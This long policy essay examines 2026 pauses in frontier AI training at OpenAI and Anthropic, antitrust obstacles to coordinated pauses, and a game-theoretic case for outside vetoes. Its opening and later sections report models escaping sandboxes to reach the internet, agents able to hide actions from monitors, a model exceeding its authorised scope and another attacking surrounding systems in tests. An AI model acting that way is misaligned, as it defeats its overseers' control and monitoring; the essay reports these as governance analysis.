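OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws.

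OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The public could not read about the tests that preceded the restart until OpenAI disclosed it on 23 October, three weeks later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or that its monitors would notice. The standard may be sensible, but OpenAI chose it and then judged that it had met it.

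Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the same systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and reported the weaknesses they had found on 22 October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this. If OpenAI had needed their approval to restart training, it might have had to wait for them to check the fixes.

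In late September OpenAI also chose to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own internal tests.

Meta's delay has the least public detail. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had put off the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. The delay is weak support for that view, since one company's willingness to wait is little evidence of what the others would do.

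### The delay of Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model for six weeks, announced on 30 November, was different because nothing had gone wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and security for the next generation of models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

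Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. It has postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the latest report, still gave the January date on 3 December. That date is a target, and Amodei has said that the delay may last longer if the safety and security work has not produced proper results by then. He said the work aims to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, but the announcement sets no test for either. In September he had written that pacing should include outside evaluators confirming that companies take adequate time, but the passage announcing the delay gives evaluators no part in deciding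 when training starts.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise this in time. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up some weeks for safety, but it can't show whether Amodei would recognise in time that safe development was impossible, because he still believes it is possible.

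### Disclosure and the terms for restarting

Outsiders had more influence over the start of these pauses than over the end. Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to find incidents it had been missing since April. No law or contract is known to have forced either company to stop, but carrying on unchanged would have been hard to defend to customers and politicians. Publicity was probably only part of the reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and Astra's test results would have called for many of them anyway.

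Both companies listed the safeguards they had added, but neither said what results would be good enough to restart. OpenAI came closest in August, ten days before it resumed the large run, when it described stronger isolation from the internet, continuous security testing and wider monitoring of training. It also said it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but not how much. On 1 September it reported that Astra had never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test where an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, had tried in 56% of cases. This is encouraging, but the large run had already restarted, and OpenAI had not published a threshold that outsiders could check the result against. Anthropic published its list after most of its training had resumed.

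### Claude Fable 5, where the government decided

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. The model had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while selected partners received the more powerful Mythos 5 without them. On 12 June the company received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

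Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to be sure of complying with the order, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not demand a general shutdown.

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the order came about because researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Most of what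 is public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, so it's hard to tell whether the government overreacted.

The government also decided when the suspension ended. On 26 June it allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards that pass some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks and address them, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), it had also agreed to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions. These terms came out of weeks of negotiation, so Anthropic could not have known them in advance.

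The government in effect had an outside veto, although its power came from export law and not from Anthropic's framework. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it the same day, which no evaluator could have made it do. But the order applied only to Anthropic, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT‑5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws.

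## Does antitrust law prevent developers from sharing a pause decision?

Developers who wanted to pause together without a government order would have to agree to do so, and American antitrust law generally restricts agreements among competitors to hold back products. No court is known to have ruled on a pause in AI development, but the risk is serious enough that a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against joining an agreement with a shared trigger for pausing. Antitrust law is, however, a poor reason for a developer to refuse an outside veto.

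### Agreements to hold back a product

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

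Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. They consider what the agreement restricts and why the companies adopted it, then weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. For a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, courts apply the per se rule and condemn the agreement without considering any justification. Such agreements so rarely help competition that courts don't think a full inquiry is worth the time. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two tests decisive for any agreement to slow AI development.

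An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit what they make, develop or sell. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, promise each other not to train a new model for six months. Their customers have to wait longer for better models, and neither company has to worry that the other will use the time to get ahead. The agreement is much like one between two steelmakers to each shut down a furnace. Alder and Birch have a better motive than the steelmakers, but a court applying the per se rule wouldn't consider it.

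The Supreme Court considered such an agreement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs much of American college sport, had limited how many football games its member colleges could televise. The Court said that it ordinarily condemns limits on output "as a matter of law" because they are so likely to harm competition. But college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some things, such as the size of the field, so the Court applied the rule of reason instead, and still struck down the television plan.

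The case leaves developers a limited argument for a shared pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry needs some cooperation between competitors to have a product at all. A pause that depends on a safety test would be new to judges. The second exception fits less well because developers have sold AI models for years without agreeing to pause.

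*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger problem for developers. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Court held that the ban was illegal and called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a company can argue that an agreement helps competition, but it can't argue that competition is bad for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act.

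Even if Alder and Birch persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, the court could therefore refuse to consider their best argument, that racing each other is dangerous. The engineers made a similar argument. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, one respondent thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

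Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in the argument that AI is different. The harm could be catastrophic, and most of the people at risk have no contract with any developer, so a court might view a pause more favourably if it follows a test result and is monitored. But the engineers' argument also concerned strangers, such as people who drive over a badly designed bridge. The AI case would have to differ in the size of the danger, and Alder's lawyers couldn't cite a ruling that makes size a defence.

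A developer cannot rely on a sympathetic federal government either. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Sherman Act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the immediate question for a developer's chief lawyer is whether the company wants years of litigation, even over an arrangement that courts might uphold.

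### Four versions of a pause

Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Testers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If Alder's model fails, Alder stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. Birch then hears of the result and stops work on its own similar models. The companies study the dangerous capability, add safeguards and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends mostly on what obliges Birch to stop.

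Antitrust law does not prevent the mildest version, in which Alder and Birch make no promises and each decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little risk in this because there is no agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 pauses were of this kind. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that on 30 November the heads of the two companies separately pointed to these pauses while calling for stricter rules.

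Alder and Birch could instead sign a contract in which they promise to hire a third party to test their models, to tell each other about failures, and to pause certain work until the models meet the thresholds. Felstead considers the antitrust risk substantial. The companies would be agreeing to limit research and supply, which a court could find illegal under the per se rule. Hiring an independent tester would not help much, because competitors would still be promising each other to stop.

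A third version removes that promise, at least formally. Alder and Birch each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Each agrees to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that the other company's model has failed. Felstead finds this "more defensible", especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion, because the companies would then have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. He still thinks the two contracts together could work like a coordinated restraint, since a failure by Alder's model would reduce Birch's output.

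In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause. This largely removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A promise in OpenAI's charter, published long before the current debate, raises some of the same difficulties. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it. An agreement on those terms might break Section 1. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so a firmer judgment would have to wait for one.

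### A credible pause and a working cartel

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. Developers would also need to verify that the others had stopped. Felstead points out that these features would make the pause more effective, but would also prove that the companies had made an agreement and show what was in it.

Cartel members normally try to hide their agreement, so plaintiffs may have to infer it from meetings and suspicious price rises. A credible pause between Alder and Birch would be set out in a contract that plaintiffs could read. The duty to report a failed test would show that the companies exchanged information about unreleased products. Inspections would show that each relied on the other to keep its word, and penalties for restarting early would make it hard to describe the pause as two independent decisions.

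Ordinary cartels need much the same things. Companies that fix prices have to agree on a price, detect anyone who undercuts it and punish them, or the arrangement soon collapses. A judge could hardly tell a safety pause from a cartel by how it works, and under the per se rule the judge cannot consider its purpose.

Alder and Birch could reduce the risk by dropping the inspections and penalties and letting each company choose when to restart. The result would be close to the voluntary pauses of 2026, in which no outsider had the final say.

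If a court applied the rule of reason, it would want to know which models a shared pause covered, how long it could last and what would end it. An arrangement that set out these terms precisely and publicly would be easier to defend than a private understanding, although developers would find it much harder to deny that they had agreed to it.

### Could a safety pause help competition?

The antitrust lawyer David Lawrence has suggested a way around the engineers' case. He argues that preventing a catastrophe can favour competition, and that a pause can be an ancillary restraint, which is a restriction that supports legitimate cooperation. For example, someone who sells a bakery might promise the buyer not to open another one next door. Courts judge such promises under the rule of reason if they are reasonably necessary to the deal.

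Suppose Alder's and Birch's latest models can both help a novice make a pathogen. The companies set up a joint project to develop a working filter and agree not to release those models until it is ready. The delay supports the project, which could give customers a product they would otherwise not have. Alder and Birch could add that a disaster might frighten customers away or lead governments to close the market. Unlike the engineers, they would be claiming that their agreement preserves competition.

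This argument justifies a short pause over a specific problem, but probably not much more. Alder and Birch would find it hard to explain why research on a filter required them to stop training altogether, or to delay a model that didn't have the problem. Holland & Knight similarly argues that a court would see an agreement to slow down together very differently from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Under the second kind of agreement, each company still decides for itself when to pause.

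The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge genuine research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government before or soon after forming a venture face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Alder and Birch could build safety tests together under the Act. But it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the participants' other research, as an agreement to pause training would. Holland & Knight therefore describes the protection as partial.

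Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop technical standards. Felstead suggests exploring whether a common auditor could qualify as one. Even if it did, the help would be limited, because the law protects the standards organisation but excludes the companies that participate in it, which here would include Alder and Birch.

Developers that sell their models in Europe also have to consider European competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid and had assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this restriction of technical development as an infringement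 by itself, even though the companies had not fixed the prices of their cars.

The carmakers had agreed to do less for public health than they could, which is nearly the opposite of a safety pause. Still, a common safety standard could have a similar effect. If Alder and Birch agreed that every model needs two weeks of safety testing, neither would have a commercial reason to test for four. The Commission did accept some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their joint work on software for dosing the fluid.

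### The request for a waiver

Felstead's 2025 paper quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. The Justice Department and the FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, so companies had even less guidance.

On 23 February 2026 the two agencies invited public comments on possible new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for joint safety work by AI developers. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, wanted the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they keep to activities such as research and testing. The Justice Department sounded more guarded. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its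 antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thus gave an unusually clear reason for companies not to coordinate without help. But he was talking about cooperation between developers, and did not say that antitrust law prevented Anthropic from giving someone else the final say over its own models.

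Mediation might not have protected developers from antitrust liability without a law authorizing their agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had coordinated their purchases argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. A White House meeting could therefore help developers agree on a pause and still leave them open to a lawsuit over it.

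Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's position is closer to Anthropic's than it sounds. Lehane was probably right that competitors may discuss safety, but he did not say that they could agree to pause.

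#### Officials and critics reply

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption strengthened the companies already in the market. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect those companies from competitors.

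By 7 October, "moat-digging" stood for the administration's response. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that is right, the companies were asking for much more than permission to talk to each other.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Some members of Congress had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

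These critics are inferring a motive that the companies implicitly deny. They are right that a joint slowdown could benefit the leading companies, which would face less pressure from each other and could design rules that suited them. But that doesn't establish why Amodei asked for a waiver, because a company that sincerely feared its next model would need one too.

Other officials said that developers didn't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who by September was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The two agencies' 2014 policy statement already lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks. Miller likewise writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination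 Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

This reassures developers that want to warn each other about a new way to break their filters, but it offers much less to those that want a shared trigger for pausing. Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement covers information such as threat signatures and defences, and doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter's remark is similarly limited, because he also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products.

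Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter wouldn't bind a state or a private plaintiff, although a court might find it persuasive. Requesting one would be a fairly easy way for developers to show that antitrust law is what keeps them from sharing a pause decision. They would have to describe the shared trigger they wanted, including who would decide and how long the pause would last.

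Congress could give firmer protection. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year senators had secured a provision in the annual defence bill that would give AI companies a narrow exemption. The provision would protect them only once it became law, and in mid-September they still had no exemption.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google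 made illegal deal*. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats the essay as an offer and the other companies' public replies as acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

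The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under the engineers' case they may not have to. They echo that decision in their complaint when they deny that competitors may "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

Proving an agreement will probably be harder. Altman says he agrees with Amodei about pacing, but that isn't necessarily a promise. The public statements set no date for all the companies to stop and no penalty for continuing. Lehane's remark that three of the companies had been working together for weeks helps the plaintiffs more, because it describes contact between competitors, but he was talking about work on safety. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged deal harmed them as customers.

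The plaintiffs might still present a later pause, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, as evidence that the company was keeping to the deal. Anthropic could answer that it had decided alone. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals a few hours after Amodei announced that delay. A plaintiff would notice the timing, though companies often respond quickly to each other's news without coordinating.

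No ruling in the case appears to have been reported so far. The case may first affect what companies are willing to say, since Amodei publicly asked for legal permission and the plaintiffs used the request against him within a week.

The FTC, unlike private plaintiffs, can act even if no one accepts an offer, because a separate law lets it challenge unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Amodei's essay had a very different purpose, but it was also a public request that competitors compete less.

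### When several companies appoint the same outsider

None of this is much of an obstacle if Alder acts alone. Suppose it signs a contract that lets an independent institute block its releases. Section 1 can apply to contracts between companies that don't compete, but a court would almost certainly use the rule of reason, and it would find that Alder had restricted only its own products and that Birch could still sell whatever it liked. Mondaq accepts that each company can choose to pace its own models, and Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. Giving such an evaluator a veto would place a far greater burden on Alder, but the evaluator still wouldn't be a competitor.

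The case is less simple if Birch appoints the same institute. If each company signs for its own reasons, and the institute judges each model separately, the companies still have no agreement with each other. Two banks can use the same accounting firm, and the firm can reject both banks' accounts, without anyone suspecting a cartel. The institute might even block both companies in the same week because their models had the same flaw, but each would be stopping because of its own test result.

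The risk rises sharply if Alder signs only on condition that Birch does. Toys "R" Us persuaded several manufacturers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each manufacturer dealt with the retailer but agreed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this amounted to an agreement among the manufacturers. An institute that carried assurances between Alder and Birch could be in the same position as Toys "R" Us, even if the two companies never met.

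Developers find conditional commitments to pause the easiest to accept, but antitrust law can make them risky to exchange. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so too. It can probably say this alone with fairly little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. If OpenAI made a matching promise in reply, a court might find that the two companies had an agreement.

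The common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme goes further, because Birch has to stop when Alder's model fails. Birch would lose sales over a test that didn't directly assess its own product. It would have little reason to accept this unless Alder had made the same promise, so a court could infer that they had a deal. The companies could leave out this requirement if an institute had a veto over each of them.

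It would be safer for the institute to write its own thresholds, because if Alder and Birch negotiated them, a plaintiff could say that the companies had agreed on limits and hired the institute to enforce them. The institute would also learn when both companies planned to release their models. If it told Alder that Birch was three months behind schedule, Alder could safely take its time, so each contract should forbid the institute from passing on such information.

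With these precautions, Alder and Birch could both hand the final decision to the same institute at fairly low antitrust risk. But neither could safely make its participation conditional on the other's, so Alder would have to sign without any assurance that Birch would ever have to stop.

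## Would accepting an outside order to stop hand the lead to rivals?

If an order stopped only one developer, that developer would lose part of its lead, and it would lose more in a longer pause. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for no longer promising to stop alone. The argument is strong against a long, open-ended veto over a single company, but much weaker against a body that can stop every leading American developer at once.

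### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic built its first framework in September 2023 around "if-then" commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, the company would need stricter safeguards. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as implying a pause whenever Anthropic thought the risks were too high.

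A footnote in the first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception that ordinary competition could trigger. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

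In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. It said that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act. American politics had also moved towards growth and competitiveness, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. The research organisation RAND had written that its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

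Anthropic also described a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody wants to hold back alone. It acknowledged that careless rivals had not yet put it in this position, but thought this likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Two of the conditional commitments set out in an appendix can require a delay, one when Anthropic is clearly ahead and the other when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Under a third, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it need not delay in the meantime.

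Neither of the commitments that can require a delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic and two competitors are about level and one of the competitors can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors would not all have contained the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has defended it. He says that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of the policy, and he wishes the original had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic was promising to stop alone. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within about two years, and he saw no way to meet the old requirements by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. In the current political climate, he expects that a company that paused alone as a warning would look alarmist, while its rivals could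 recruit and raise money more easily. He also thinks that a developer calling for a general halt has more credibility if it is at the front of the field.

Williams and Freund are less sure about the effect of a pause. They think it would have shown credibly that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act on the collective problem. They also report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let readers believe the promise was binding. Critics remembered employees saying that the policy bound the company, and said that some people had based career decisions on it. If the promise had always depended on rivals, they argued, Anthropic should have said so prominently.

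The critics have a point, since few readers would have expected a footnote to change the meaning of the main promise. A rival had even less reason to rely on that promise, because Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy once it became hard to keep. Karnofsky accepts that the new commitments about competitors mostly signal intentions, and that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

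### OpenAI's clauses about rivals

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can treat a careless rival as a reason to relax safeguards and keep going, but its charter makes a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence a reason to stop competing. In both cases, OpenAI itself judges how careful the rival is.

The charter suggests that whether losing the lead is a disaster depends on who takes over. Anthropic's supporters make a similar argument. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. With those odds, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone.

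But Birch can say the same about Alder. Each company knows its own precautions better than its rival's and has reason to think well of them. If both believe they are the more careful developer, at least one is wrong, but both will keep going. An outside body that could compare their safeguards would be better able to judge.

### A game with two developers

The collective-action argument is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose Alder and Birch have each found the same danger in their newest models, and each must decide whether to pause. The invented scores below represent everything the companies care about, including profit, their place in the race and the chance of a disaster.

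| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| Alder continues | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

Alder doesn't know what Birch will do, but it does better by continuing either way. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Birch continues, Alder gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Game theorists call continuing a dominant strategy. Birch reasons in the same way, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had paused.

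Now suppose an institute has a veto over Alder alone and orders it to pause. Birch still does best by continuing, so Birch gets 4 and Alder gets 1. Without the veto, Alder would get 2. Alder's managers would therefore have a sound reason to refuse the veto, even if they wanted both companies to pause.

Suppose instead that an outside body can impose a penalty of 2 on any developer that continues. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 − 2 = 2 by continuing, which is less than the 3 it would get by pausing. If Birch continues, Alder gets 2 − 2 = 0 by continuing, which is less than the 1 it would get by pausing. Each company now does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause and get 3, which is more than Alder would get with no outside body. Any penalty greater than 1 would have this effect, and neither company would incur it because both would pause.

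The game assumes that both companies prefer a joint pause to a race, but Karnofsky doubts that the whole industry does. He thinks some companies slightly behind the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A company in fourth place might dislike even a joint pause, because it would stay in fourth place. It would be unlikely to agree to a shared trigger voluntarily, so the leaders would need a law to make it pause.

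#### Promising to pause if others do

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society, said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. This prediction is weaker than a commitment, but it suggests that Anthropic would give up the 4 points from racing ahead while its rivals paused.

If two companies each promise to pause once the other has, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. For a pause to happen, one has to go first or both have to stop on an agreed date. An outside body could set that date, since antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree on one themselves.

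Alder and Birch might both keep pausing without a penalty if they face the same choice many times. Suppose they both pause every month, and each will stop pausing for good if the other cheats. If Alder cheats, it gets 4 points instead of 3 that month, but 2 instead of 3 every month afterward. Cheating therefore leaves Alder worse off unless it cares very little about the future. In an opinion article for Mint, three Berkeley professors make a similar argument about governments, which they say should see themselves as playing a repeated game.

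The argument fails if one month's advantage could decide the race. A developer that expected its next model to build the one after it, and so on at increasing speed, might think Birch would have no later rounds in which to retaliate. The argument also fails if Birch can't tell that Alder has cheated.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

A penalty deters a company only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. If the penalty is 2 and an inspector catches half of the companies that continue, the expected penalty is 1, which only equals the gain from continuing. The inspector would have to catch more than half to make pausing the better choice. With a penalty of 4, catching slightly more than a quarter would be enough.

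Catching a company that trains models during a halt is difficult, because few outsiders can enter the data centres where training takes place. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a simple rule for a temporary halt. Companies would have to either use their computing power to answer customers' requests or leave it idle. An inspector would not have to decide whether an experiment was meant to study safety or to make a stronger model, because both would be banned.

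Even this rule has loopholes. Birch could store data for a later training run, and its engineers could keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. It could also have another company use Birch's model to produce training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers send them. It thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the rule, but would prefer auditors with extensive access inside each company.

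In September, Amodei argued that voluntary cooperation between companies would go better if embedded evaluators could verify what each was doing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned Anthropic's own delay, asking whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. An evaluator who had seen the original schedule could answer that question.

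#### A limit on capability

Developers could also agree on how capable a model may be, rather than when to stop. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026).

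Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI puts GPT-4's log perplexity at about 0.91. Its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and the company expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. These figures come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the plan.

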